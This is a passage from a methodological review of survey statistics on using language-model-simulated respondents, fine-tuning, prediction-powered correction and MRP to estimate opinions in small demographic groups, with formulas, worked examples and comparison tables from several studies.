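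Adding detail to the profiles increases disagreement without making the group's average more accurate. Peng and colleagues' full twins gave more varied answers than twins with only 14 demographic facts, and their answers correlated better with those of the people they simulated, but their population averages were no more accurate. Those averages differed from the human ones by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from asking only ten people. For a cell with thirty real respondents, the direct estimate of the average would usually be closer.

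Morris and colleagues report that larger simulations and newer models didn't help in Verasight's tests. Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people changed the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and newer models and live news sometimes made answers worse. Having GPT-5.4 reason through each person's background before answering did lower the average error, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, but the final version still had large errors for Democrats and Republicans.

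Marketers and communication researchers use audience segmentation to divide a population by attitudes and habits as well as demographics, so that each segment contains people who think alike. A simulation can then get its disagreement from the mix of segments instead of relying on the model to produce it within one broad group. Qin and colleagues tried six versions of this approach on an American survey about climate change, using Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The versions differed in how many facts described each segment and how the researchers chose those facts.

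Adding a moderate amount of detail to the descriptions sometimes helped, but adding more didn't reliably improve the results and could make them worse. Short descriptions often matched or beat long ones, especially at reproducing differences between segments. Facts taken from an established survey instrument best preserved the shape of the answer distribution, while facts chosen by statistical analysis of the data best reproduced the gaps between segments. An analyst therefore has to decide which error matters more before choosing a version. Every version still had too little variation.

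Segmentation also requires knowing what share of the group each segment makes up, which may be unknown for a small group. Suppose Black Republicans fall into two segments, one with 80% support for a climate policy and the other with 20%. Support in the whole group is 50% if the segments are equally large, but 38% if the first segment makes up only 30% of the group. An analyst who borrowed the shares from Republicans in general could therefore be wrong by 12 points, even with a perfect simulation of each segment. With thirty real respondents, the estimate of each segment's share would have a standard error of about 9 points, and with none, the analyst would have to guess.

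## Correcting simulated answers with a small real sample

Researchers can improve a simulation with a few real answers by training the language model on them, or by using them to estimate the error in the model's average and subtracting it. The benefits of training might extend to groups that the survey missed. Correcting the average comes with a statistical guarantee, but only for the population that supplied the real answers.

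### Training on survey results

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions, each for one group on one question. They trained models on the 3,229 questions from Pew's panel and kept the other 133, from the General Social Survey, for testing. In training, the model reads a group label (such as living in the South) and a question, and gives each answer letter a probability. The training then adjusts the model to reduce

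$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the real share of the group choosing option $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the model's probability. This penalty becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, so it discourages near-unanimous simulated groups.

The test measured how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. On about 500 Pew questions that weren't in the training data, fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama-3-70B. With a prompt alone, the smaller model was only slightly better than spreading answers evenly over the options, which scored 0.178. Resampling the real respondents gave a noise floor of 0.031. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32 to 46%, but the distances they list for the four models give 32 to 40%.

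The gains from fine-tuning extended to groups outside the training data. None of the 22 training groups was an age group, yet fine-tuning closed 45% of the gap between the prompted model and the noise floor for age groups, compared with 47% for the training groups. The training data also covered only two levels of education, but the model reproduced the tendency of people with similar schooling to give similar answers.

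Each of the 22 training groups is defined by a single attribute, and so are the age, education and political groups held out as new groups. People over 65 aren't entirely new, because the training data already included older people among the Protestants, Republicans and women. Suh and colleagues didn't hold out any combination of attributes, and they list intersections among the open questions. Pew releases individual answers, so researchers could train on some pairs of attributes and test on others.

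### A separate adjustment for each attribute

A more recent method, PARADE, does hold out whole combinations. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. PARADE has one such module for each attribute value, such as "Muslim" or "retired", and one shared module for the format of survey answers. To simulate a person, it adds the relevant modules to the model:

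$$W + \Delta W_{\text{shared}} + \sum_{d} w_d\, \Delta W_{d}$$

Here $W$ is the original weights, $\Delta W_d$ is the module for the person's value on attribute $d$, and $w_d$ is a learned weight for that attribute. With eight attributes from the World Values Survey, PARADE needs 107 modules, compared with 3.4 million if every combination of values had its own module.

Cao and colleagues justify adding modules by assuming that a person's attributes are independent of each other among people who give the same answer. Under that assumption, the odds for a combined group are the product of the odds for its single attributes, divided by the population's odds once for each attribute after the first. In the earlier example, 70% of Black adults, 30% of Republicans and 55% of everyone supported a policy. For Black Republicans this gives

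$$\frac{70}{30}\times\frac{30}{70}\div\frac{55}{45} = 0.82$$

or 45%, the same as the additive baseline. The correspondence is only approximate inside a language model, where adding weights doesn't exactly add their effects on the answers. But PARADE has no module for an interaction, and Cao and colleagues leave that to future work.

PARADE was trained on 700 people and tested on people whose exact combination of eight attributes never appeared in training, although each single attribute did. The test questions were also new. With Llama-3.1-8B, the distance from the real distribution was 0.169 for PARADE, 0.251 for the best competing method and 0.265 for persona prompting. In the standard test, which didn't require new combinations, PARADE's distance was about the same (0.172). That similarity isn't very reassuring, because with eight attributes nearly everyone has a new combination. Of what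 appears to be a pool of 1,000 held-out people, 915 qualified.

The bigger problem is that the scoring can't show whether a method gets each small group right. Few people share all eight attributes, so Cao and colleagues pooled the 100 people in each test and compared the simulated and real distributions of their answers to each question. An otherwise accurate method that swapped the opinions of two equally large groups would still get a perfect score.

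Individual predictions would expose such a swap, but PARADE had almost no advantage on them. With Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted 47.6% of people's answers correctly, compared with 47.5% for a method that received no demographic information. PARADE may mostly restore a realistic spread of answers without identifying which groups hold which views. The result doesn't prove that its modules are useless, because accuracy penalises a method for reproducing disagreement. Cao and colleagues compared PARADE only with other language-model methods, not with MRP or the additive combination of real results.

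### Training on a pilot of 74 people

Few organisations have thousands of past questions to train on, but many run a small pilot before a survey. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much a simulator could learn from such a pilot. They used a Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They treated 74 randomly chosen respondents as the pilot and tested the simulator on the other 1,392.

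For each person, Choi and colleagues calculated discernment, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. They judged the simulations on three measures. Structural fidelity is how closely the simulated correlations between discernment and twelve personal characteristics match the real ones (1 is a perfect match). Marginal fidelity is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of discernment, so lower is better. Individual fidelity is the correlation between simulated and real discernment across people.

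| Method | Structural | Marginal (distance) | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned, answers written as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, answers from an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The two fine-tuned versions were trained on data from the same 74 people and differ only in how the model outputs its answer, yet one did better than all the prompts on these measures and the other did worse than the better prompt. The first version's lead over that prompt is clear only on the marginal measure, because the uncertainty intervals overlap on the other two. Each result comes from a single pilot and a single training run.

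Choi and colleagues held out people but no combinations of attributes. The best simulator's structural score fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 (interval 0 to 0.65) for conservatives, even though a single attribute defines that group. A random pilot of 74 would include only about eleven conservatives, and far fewer elderly conservatives or conservative women with degrees. A simulator can therefore learn a population's general pattern from a pilot and still get the pattern wrong for a group with very few members in the pilot.

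### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require a better simulator. The analyst simulates answers for a large number $N$ of profiles from the population, and also for the $n$ people who gave real answers. The estimate is the average simulated answer plus the average gap between real and simulated answers in the small sample:

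$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \hat y_j\right)$$

Suppose 47% of 10,000 simulated adults support a policy. Among 100 real adults, 43% support it, but the model predicted 49% for those same 100. That prediction is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 47 − 6 = 41%. The analyst can also start from the real 43%. The model's prediction is 2 points higher for the 100 people than for the population, which suggests that the sample is slightly too favourable, so the estimate moves down 2 points to 41%.

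If the people and profiles are random draws from the same population, the estimate has no bias, however bad the model is. A model that is 30 points too high for everyone does no harm, because the gap in the small sample removes the whole error. What the model does affect is the variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat y)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-\hat y)}{n}$$

Adding simulated profiles shrinks the first term toward zero, but shrinking the second requires more real people or a model that better predicts which people will say yes. If the model predicts poorly, the estimate is less precise than one based on the real answers alone, because the gaps between real and simulated answers vary more than the real answers do.

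A tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids this by multiplying every simulated answer by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With unlimited profiles, its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,\hat y) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat y)}{n}$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \text{Cov}(y,\hat y)/\text{Var}(\hat y)$. Substituting that value leaves $\text{Var}(y)(1-r^2)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. So 100 real answers become worth $100/(1-r^2)$. The table compares this with the untuned version, assuming that simulated answers vary as much as real ones.

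| Correlation $r$ | Worth of 100 real answers, untuned | Worth of 100 real answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

At the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, 100 interviews would become worth 104.

The gain is likely to be smaller still within a narrow group. Much of a model's success at predicting political answers comes from party, which all Black Republicans share. If the prompts contain only the attributes that define the group, every member gets the same prompt. The correlation between simulated and real answers within the group is then zero, and the tuned estimate is the same as the direct estimate. The profiles need attributes that vary within the group, such as age, state and income, and the analyst needs a population table showing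 how common each profile is. Even with a correlation of 0.3, thirty real Black Republicans would give only the precision of 33, and the margin of error would fall from 18 points to 17.

### How much correction helps in practice

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested training and correction together. They used a dietary survey of 8,500 Americans and two questions from Pew's panel, one comparing people's living standards with their parents' and one rating the Supreme Court's impartiality. They simulated each person's answer with four small models and used 100 real answers for the correction. The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true average, and the range of gains in effective sample size with the tuned version.

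| Simulator | Error, uncorrected | Error, untuned correction | Error, tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same people's earlier answers | 35% | 7% | 3% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86% | 19% | 3% | 1–2% |
| Prompt with demographics | 56% | 11% | 4% | 3–6% |
| Prompt with a persona from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | 1–14% |

Krsteski and colleagues describe this as reducing bias below 5% with as few as 100 real answers. On average that is nearly right (the last row is 5.35%), but the low bias comes mostly from the real answers. The average $\lambda$ was 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the real answers, which would have been fairly accurate alone. For example, if answers about living standards have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the six-point scale,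 the average of 100 answers would typically miss the true average of 3.16 by about 3%.

The gains in effective sample size are a better measure of what the simulation added. At best, 100 real answers plus the simulated ones gave the precision of 114 real answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and real answers. The untuned version of the correction lost precision in every case, by 14 to 73%.

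Krsteski and colleagues also tried different splits of 1,000 real answers from the dietary survey between training and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. It averaged about 1.2% when at most 200 answers were used for training and 3.0% when 600 or more were. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction, unless the aim is to build a simulator for follow-up questions.

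For a single question, even 200 answers may be too many to set aside for training. The remaining 800 match the precision of the original 1,000 only if $800/(1-r^2)$ reaches 1,000, which requires a correlation of about 0.45. The gains in the table all imply lower correlations. Training makes more sense when the same simulator will answer many questions. An analyst with thirty answers from one cell has none to spare for training.

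The correction fails if analysts use the same answers to train the model and to measure its error. Choi and colleagues explain that a model that has memorised its training answers reproduces them perfectly, so the measured gap is zero and there is nothing to subtract, even though the model can still be badly wrong about everyone else. Their pilot also shows that correction can make a good simulation worse. One prompt put the average rating of false claims at 2.02, close to the true 2.04, but correction moved it to 2.11. Correction moved all four prompts to 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because the 74 people in the pilot happened to believe false claims slightly more than the population did.

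### Which questions should get the real respondents

Suppose a survey has many questions but the budget doesn't allow enough people to answer all of them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show how to divide the interviews. They call the variance that remains after tuned correction a question's rectification difficulty, $A_q$, which is normally $\text{Var}(y)(1-r^2)$. The best number of real respondents for question $q$ is proportional to

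$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where $w_q$ is the question's importance and $c_q$ is the cost of one answer. For two evenly split yes-or-no questions with correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, equal importance and equal cost, the rule divides 200 respondents into 109 and 91.

The accuracy of a model's average is a poor guide to how much weight its simulated answers should get. If 60% of people support a policy and the model gives 60% for every person, its average is perfect, but it can't improve on the real answers because it doesn't predict who disagrees. A model that puts every rating exactly one point too high has the wrong average, but correcting it would take almost no real answers. Many survey questions resemble the first example. The best weight on the simulated answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in a dataset of digital twins and for 40 of 133 in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study.

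The difficulty of a new question is unknown before anyone answers it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model to predict it from the wording of past questions. Compared with equal numbers of respondents and no simulation, the full method reduced mean squared error by 11.4% in the twins dataset and 10.5% in the election study, which is equivalent to saving about one interview in ten. Most of the benefit came from moving respondents between questions, since tuned correction with equal numbers reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Some of the benefit could probably be achieved without a language model, because questions on which people hardly disagree require fewer respondents anyway.

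The same formula could divide interviews among cells instead of questions. Someone who cares mainly about Black Republicans would give that cell a high importance and interview far more of them than their share of the population would call for.

### When the real answers come from other people

The guarantee behind all these corrections holds only if the real respondents and the simulated profiles come from the same population. If the respondents joined an opt-in panel, the correction moves the estimate toward the opinions of people who join such panels. Krsteski and colleagues assume simple random sampling, so an analyst with ordinary survey data would also have to use the survey weights in both averages.

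A correction that is right for a whole population can be wrong for groups within it. Suppose a model's estimate is 10 points too high for all adults but only 2 points too high for Black Republicans. Subtracting 10 points from every group's estimate corrects the national figure but leaves the one for Black Republicans 8 points too low.

Krsteski and colleagues found a mild version of this in the dietary survey when they applied one overall correction to seven groups. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, from 5.8% to 3.5% for Black respondents and from 7.8% to 4.8% for Mexican Americans, but it rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Only four of the seven groups ended up with an error below 5%. Each group was defined by a single attribute and had at least 700 members in the data. Krsteski and colleagues warn that sparse or unrepresentative real data can pull corrections toward the majority's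 pattern and leave systematic errors for minorities.

With thirty real answers from a cell, the analyst can measure the model's error there, but only imprecisely. If the cell has no real answers, the correction has to come from other cells, as in an age-based correction that researchers tested in Korea. The remaining bias in the estimate is the model's bias in the unobserved cell minus its bias in the cells that supplied the correction, and interviewing more people in those cells doesn't reduce it.

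Which group a correction is borrowed from can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, 55% of everyone, 70% of Black adults and 30% of Republicans support a policy. Suppose nobody interviewed any Black Republicans. A language model estimates support at 50% for everyone, 64% for Black adults and 36% for Republicans. It also estimates 36% for Black Republicans, because it ignores race when the prompt mentions party.

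| Source of the correction | Model's error there (points) | Corrected estimate for Black Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −5 | 41% |
| Black adults | −6 | 42% |
| Republicans | +6 | 30% |
| Additive combination of the three errors | −6 + 6 + 5 = +5 | 31% |

The estimates from these corrections range from 30% to 42%, even though each correction could rest on thousands of interviews and have a margin of error of a point or two. The additive correction, which looks the most careful, takes the additive combination of real results (45%) and adds the model's interaction. The model's single-attribute answers imply 64 + 36 − 50 = 50% for Black Republicans, but it gave 36%, so its apparent interaction is −14 points. In this example, the interaction exists only because the model ignored race, and the correction includes that error in the estimate.

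## Comparing simulated respondents with MRP on groups left out of the data

The corrected estimates for Black Republicans in the last example differ by up to 12 points, and without interviews nobody can tell which is closest. But researchers can take a group that did respond, hide its answers and have each method predict them. Kim (2026) ran this test in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, using the same real data for simulated respondents and MRP. Earlier studies of simulation had left out this comparison.

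### Fourteen groups of Koreans, real and simulated

The real answers come from the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey, a national household survey. Its 8,675 respondents aged ten and over fall into 14 cells (two sexes by seven age bands). They said whether they used services such as YouTube, messengers, social networks and paid subscriptions. For each cell, Kim treated the weighted result from all its respondents as the true value.

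For each test, Kim drew a small calibration sample of 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 people and gave it to ten methods, with 200 draws of each size. These are totals for the whole country, so a sample of 50 has about four people per cell. In the hardest version of the test, Kim left each of the 14 cells out of the sample in turn, and the methods had to predict the missing cell. The main results cover six questions because two of the methods used the 2023 survey, which lacked the questions on AI services and short-form video.

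The simulated answers came from an earlier study, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026). Kim and Cho had Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, an open-weight Korean model, each answer as about 8,000 invented people. The profiles of these people came from a public NVIDIA collection. Their demographic attributes match official statistics, and another language model wrote their life stories. A full panel from Gemini cost about $25.

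Without correction, these panels were less accurate than giving every cell the national average. Over all eight questions, the average error across the 14 cells was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE, compared with 11.6 for the national average. The panels' errors rose to about 22 points when the prompt gave only age and sex, which suggests that the life stories helped, whereas invented biographies did badly in Lee and colleagues' tests. But the full profiles also listed occupation, education and province, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

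### Three ways to use a simulated panel

A simulated panel can serve as a fixed prior, which is a starting estimate for each cell that real answers then revise. Let $p_0$ be the simulated share in a cell, and let $\kappa$ be the number of real respondents that this starting estimate counts for. If $y$ of the cell's $n$ real respondents say yes, the revised estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{y + \kappa p_0}{n + \kappa}$$

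Suppose the simulated share is 60% and $\kappa$ is 20. If 3 of 10 real respondents say yes, the estimate is (3 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%. If the cell has no respondents, $y$ and $n$ are both zero, which leaves

$$\hat p = \frac{\kappa p_0}{\kappa} = p_0$$

The estimate is again the simulated 60%. The method learns $\kappa$ from the other cells, but $\kappa$ cancels, so interviews in those cells cannot change the estimate. In Kim's test, the error on held-out cells was 14.42 points with 50 real respondents and 14.43 with 800. When the starting estimate came from the previous year's survey, the error was lower because the source was better, but it stayed at 3.67 points as respondents were added. MRP also uses priors, but its cells share them, so answers from one cell can change the estimate for another.

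Bias correction instead measures the panel's error in the cells that have respondents and subtracts a predicted error from every cell. Kim predicted the error from age, using a straight line. Suppose the panel is 20 points too high for people in their twenties, 10 points too high for people in their thirties and right for people in their forties. The line implies that it is 10 points too low for people in their fifties, so a simulated 40% for that group becomes 50%.

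The correction adds noise from the small real sample, so it helps only when the source has a large bias to remove. For the previous year's survey, which was already accurate, correction with 100 respondents raised the error on held-out cells from 3.7 to 5.6 points, while correction with 800 lowered it to 3.3.

The third option puts the panel inside MRP as one more predictor:

$$\text{logit}(p_c) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sex}_c + u_{\text{age}(c)} + \gamma\,(s_c - \bar s)$$

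Here $s_c$ is the logit of the simulated share in cell $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average of these logits over all cells. The model estimates $\gamma$ from the cells that have respondents. If the simulated shares don't help predict real ones, $\gamma$ should be near zero, which leaves ordinary MRP.

This arrangement can make use of a simulated panel even when its percentages are badly wrong. Suppose simulated use of a service falls from 90% among the young to 10% among the old, while real use falls only from 80% to 60%. The simulated drop is 4.5 times too large on the logit scale, so $\gamma$ would be about 0.22, ignoring the model's other terms. A held-out cell with a simulated share of 30% would get an estimate of 67%, instead of the 30% that a fixed prior would have given it.

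### Errors on the held-out cells

The table shows the average error in points on held-out cells, by the number of real respondents in the whole sample. Most entries for the stronger MRP and the combined models are the error of ordinary MRP plus the difference that Kim reports.

| Method | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE panel as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
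| Average of all real respondents | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| EXAONE panel as a predictor in MRP | 10.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Stronger MRP | 9.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| EXAONE panel with bias correction | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Gemini panel as a predictor in MRP | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

With 50 respondents, the corrected panel beats ordinary MRP by 1.6 points. With 100, the two are level, and with 800, MRP is ahead by 3.3 points. More data can't help the corrected panel much, because most of its remaining error isn't linear in age.

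The straight-line correction put the corrected panel at some disadvantage. Kim and Cho also used the data to choose among several forms of correction, and usually ended up with a curve. With roughly 2,400 real respondents, this flexible version lowered the error on held-out cells from 9.6 to 6.2 points for Gemini and from 7.7 to 5.7 for EXAONE. Those figures cover eight questions instead of six, so they aren't exactly comparable with the table. Still, MRP reached 4.6 points with a third as many people, so a better curve probably wouldn't change the ranking in larger samples.

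Simulation had seemed useful for held-out cells in Kim and Cho's work because the corrected panels beat an ordinary regression on age and sex, which missed by 8.6 points, but they had not compared the panels with MRP. Kim's later study partly tested that finding. Kim registered the design, methods and predictions in August 2026, after a pilot with 100 respondents, so the predictions were not blind. One method counted as better than another only if the middle 95% of the 200 differences in error all favoured it.

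The central prediction was that simulation would beat the statistical methods on held-out cells. The 40 registered comparisons tested the fixed prior and the bias correction, each with two language models and at five sample sizes, against two statistical methods. Ten favoured simulation, 22 favoured the statistical methods and eight were undecided. All ten wins for simulation were against a method that ignores age and sex, so its prediction for a held-out cell is close to the average of the other cells. Simulation had no registered win over MRP. The corrected EXAONE panel came closest, with a lower error than MRP in 92.5% of the draws of 50 people. That is decent evidence of an average advantage at that size, but it doesn't meet the rule for a win.

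Kim built the stronger MRP and the combined models only after seeing these results. The stronger MRP shares information between neighbouring age bands and adds an interaction between age and sex. It removes most of the corrected panel's lead at 50 respondents without using any simulation. The Gemini combination beats both versions of MRP at every sample size in the table, but its lead over the stronger one at 800 respondents is too small to pass Kim's rule.

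The EXAONE combination did no better than the stronger MRP, so the benefit depends heavily on the language model. EXAONE was slightly ahead when the corrected panels were compared, so that ranking didn't predict which model would help. Kim attributes this to the combined model using the pattern of differences between cells rather than the panel's percentages. This fits Kim and Cho's finding that Gemini greatly exaggerated how much more common digital habits are among the young, while EXAONE's errors varied less with age. The combined model can correct an exaggerated pattern by giving it a smaller coefficient, but it can't add a pattern that the panel lacks.

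### Teenagers who were all nineteen

The survey's teenage cells cover ages ten to nineteen. The NVIDIA collection contains nobody under nineteen, so every simulated teenager was nineteen, compared with 15.5% of the real ones. The EXAONE panel's answers differed from those of the real teenage cells by 11.8 points on average, but from those of real nineteen-year-olds by 7.5. Part of that 7.5 is noise, because the survey had 75 nineteen-year-olds.

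Reweighting could not have fixed this, because there were no younger personas to weight up. When Kim dropped the two teenage cells, the corrected panel's lead over MRP at 50 respondents grew from 1.6 to 2.5 points and passed the registered rule. Its lead over the stronger MRP was 1.0 point, which did not pass. Kim decided to drop the cells after the results were in, though Kim and Cho had already documented the mismatch.

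An analyst can check for this problem before generating any answers. Kim and Cho list the collection's attributes as sex, age, education, occupation, region and household type. Religion isn't among them, so an analyst who wanted elderly Korean atheists would have to add atheism to profiles written without it, and the life stories in those profiles might not fit.

### Intervals that miss too often

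Three methods gave 95% intervals, but none of them contained the true value 95% of the time. Kim calculated coverage over all eight questions. When no cell was held out, MRP's intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. Coverage fell because extra data narrowed the intervals without removing the error from the model's assumptions. If errors are roughly normal, intervals with 82% coverage would have to be almost 50% wider to reach 95%.

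Coverage was lowest where the model had to extrapolate furthest. Intervals from MRP models fitted to 2024 answers contained the 2025 values 69% of the time with 50 respondents and only 52% with 800. With 100 respondents, coverage was 68% in the quarter of cells with shares nearest 0 or 100%. A fixed prior from the Gemini panel had coverage of 53 to 56% on held-out cells. The combined models gave better estimates but still had MRP's problem of low coverage, at 80 to 89% when no cell was held out.

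Some errors were also much larger than the average. With 50 respondents, MRP's worst prediction for a held-out cell was off by 49.5 points, compared with 42.4 for the fixed prior, even though the fixed prior was the least accurate method on average. The worst case matters to someone who needs a figure for just one group, although a prior's error has no built-in limit.

### Why this was an easy test

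Kim hid one cell at a time, so when women over 70 were missing, the data still included men over 70 and women of every other age. The smallest cells had a little under 250 members in the full survey, and none was an unusual combination like Black Republicans. The questions were about media use, which varies strongly with age, but opinions on abortion or taxes may not follow such a simple pattern.

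The Gemini panel probably helped mostly by adding knowledge of how media use changes with age. Fifty respondents reveal much less about that than 800 do, so the gain over ordinary MRP shrank from 2.8 points at 50 respondents to 0.9 at 800. The stronger MRP achieved part of the same gain just by treating age as ordered.

For Black Republicans, simulation would have to supply the interaction between race and party, which Kim's cells hardly test. In a survey of 10,000 Americans, the separate effects of race and party would explain the main patterns, so $\gamma$ would depend mostly on whether simulated interactions match real ones in the cells that have respondents. If language models neglect one attribute of a pair as often as Rennard and Xypolopoulos found, $\gamma$ should be close to zero and the combined model would add little to MRP.

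Kim and Cho give two further reasons for caution about reusing a correction. The Korean question about short-form video called it a kind of "OTT" service, a term that suggests paid streaming. When they replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini personas who used short-form video rose from 32% to 77%. In a separate experiment, shuffling the order of the questions raised the share by 27 points. An error measured on one question is therefore a poor guide to the error on another.

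Corrections also worked poorly a year later. Kim and Cho applied corrections learned in 2024 to a panel simulated for 2025, and the errors were 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE. Using the 2025 national average for every cell gave an error of 12.0 points.

### Putting simulated answers through MRP

Gordon and colleagues (2026), at the survey platform Prolific, simulated the members of a politically representative online sample of 996 Americans and ran MRP on the simulated answers. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating each participant from demographics produced roughly three times the error of asking a language model once for the overall distribution. Adding interview transcripts reduced the error, but not below that of the single question. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one answer cut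 the error by 35 to 48%, and MRP did not reduce the remaining error.

This is because poststratification corrects only the mix of people, which an analyst can get right when choosing the profiles. If a model's answers are 10 points too high in every cell, any weighted average of them is also 10 points too high. Partial pooling doesn't help either, because it pulls each cell toward a pattern fitted to the same model's answers. In Kim's combined model, by contrast, real answers determine how much the simulated ones count.

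Gordon and colleagues also found that no simulation was as accurate as a second human sample. That finding favors Prolific's business, which is recruiting human participants. The study concerned national results, so it doesn't show whether simulation could help with a group that the survey missed. The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at predicting the most popular one, so someone who tested methods only on the most popular answer could have chosen it.

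### Using a language model to read real people

Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, use a language model to classify real people instead of simulating respondents. They collected posts by X users who mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to fill in a survey record for each user, based on the user's profile and recent posts, with age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, state, past vote and current vote. Finally, they used MRP to turn the records into estimates for each state. The model can mislabel users, but the records are based on real people's opinions, so this method could add information about a group that a survey missed.

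People who post about politics on X are far from typical, and weighting by demographics doesn't fully correct for that. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction based on national polling averages. If a candidate's supporters make up a share $a$ of the sample and a share $b$ of the population, the model subtracts

$$\ln\frac{a/b}{(1-a)/(1-b)}$$

from every cell on the logit scale. With 60% in the sample and 51% in the population, the correction is 0.37. It turns 60% support in a cell into 51%, and 80% into 73%. This requires a good national estimate of the very opinion in question. It also assumes that supporters are over-represented to the same degree in every cell, which may not hold if, say, Black Republicans are unusually reluctant to post.

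The table shows the typical error in the gap between Trump and Biden across states, and how often the 90% intervals contained the result.

| Source of the estimate | Typical error (points) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459 X users, read from 10 posts each | 6 | 65% |
| 30,154 X users, read from at least 5 posts each | 10 | 14% |
| X users read by paid human workers | 11 | 47% |
| MRP on a high-quality academic survey | 3 | 100% |
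| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 | 88% |
| 2016 result plus the actual national change | 3 | 99% |

An error of 6 points is impressive for records that cost about a cent each (access to X's data was free in 2020, but no longer is). A sample with seven times as many users but less text from each gave a worse estimate with narrower intervals. The last row shows how well an old result can predict a new one, although it relies on the national change, which nobody knows before an election. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ran to September 2021, so the model may have learned who won. Cerina and Duch think this hardly affected labels made one user at a time, and they point to their later polls of the 2024 election.

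Labelling errors would be a bigger problem for small groups than for states. People wrongly labelled as members of a rare group could outnumber its real members, as people who falsely claim membership do in opt-in panels. Compared with a second human reader's labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo's would have moved a net 590 of every 1,000 users into the top income bracket. An analyst looking for elderly Black atheists on X would also find only those whose posts reveal their age, race and atheism.

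### Choosing a method by the data that exist

If an earlier survey asked the same question and reached enough of the group, its result is the benchmark. In Kim's test, the previous year's figures were off by 3.7 points, and the best combined model needed 800 new respondents to match that accuracy on held-out cells. The old survey's advantage came from its size (9,699 people). When Kim drew equally small samples from both years, MRP on the new answers was more accurate at every sample size.

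Old figures become inaccurate when opinion or behaviour changes quickly. Use of generative AI in Korea, which was not among the six questions in the main test, rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025. An analyst who knows the new national figure can shift every cell by the same amount on the logit scale. Here the shift is 1.07, which would raise a cell at 5% to 13% and a cell at 40% to 66%. If the new survey includes members of the group, the analyst can instead use the old figure as the fixed prior in the formula above. For cells with respondents, this lowered the error from 3.7 to 2.9 points with 400 new respondents in total, but raised it to 4.6 with 50.

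When there is no earlier survey but the current one reached some of the group, MRP should be the first choice. With 100 respondents and no held-out cell, its error was 6.5 points, about what direct estimates would have with 384 respondents. Adding the Gemini panel as a predictor lowered the error by 1.7 points with 50 respondents and by 0.2 with 800. Trying the panel takes few resources, but an analyst should hide some observed cells, predict them with and without it, and keep it only if it lowers the error. Bias correction is a poor choice for observed cells in a survey of any size. Even with 800 respondents, its error was 6.8 points, compared with 3.0 for MRP.

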